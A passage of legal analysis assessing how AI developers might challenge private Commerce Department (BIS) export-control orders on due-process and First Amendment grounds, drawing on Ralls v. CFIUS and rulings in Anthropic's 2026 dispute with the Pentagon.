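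The government can reply that section 4813(a)(15) expressly allows BIS to inform people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. It can add that the recipient knows what it must do, can apply for a licence and can ask BIS to reconsider, and that publishing the letter might reveal intelligence or prompt a foreign buyer to find another supplier. It can also cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

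These replies are convincing for a typical letter that stops one shipment of chips to one suspicious customer, but weaker when an order interferes with property or business inside the United States. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit still heard a due-process claim and held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. A developer that had to shut down a service for its American customers could make a similar argument.

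In an emergency, the government can often act first and hold the hearing afterwards. A developer would therefore be more likely to get the unclassified evidence and a prompt hearing than to have the order cancelled immediately. Its customers would be less likely to succeed, because courts generally do not treat indirect losses from an order against someone else as a denial of due process. Changji Esquel raised a due-process claim, but the D.C. Circuit did not decide it.

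Two rulings in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon suggest that such cases can be unpredictable. In February and March 2026, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Retaliation for speech violates the First Amendment. The judge also described the government's evidence as "slim" in the order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

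A month later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case arose under the Export Control Reform Act, but a developer that received a private order from BIS after criticizing the government could bring the same kind of retaliation claim, and section 4821 should not prevent a court from hearing it.

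A published reporting rule with a numerical threshold would avoid most of these objections, since every developer could read it and BIS would have little room to single anyone out. A private letter demanding reports from one company would be more suspect, though less so than an order to stop exporting, because the company could file the report and keep operating while it disputed BIS's power to demand it.
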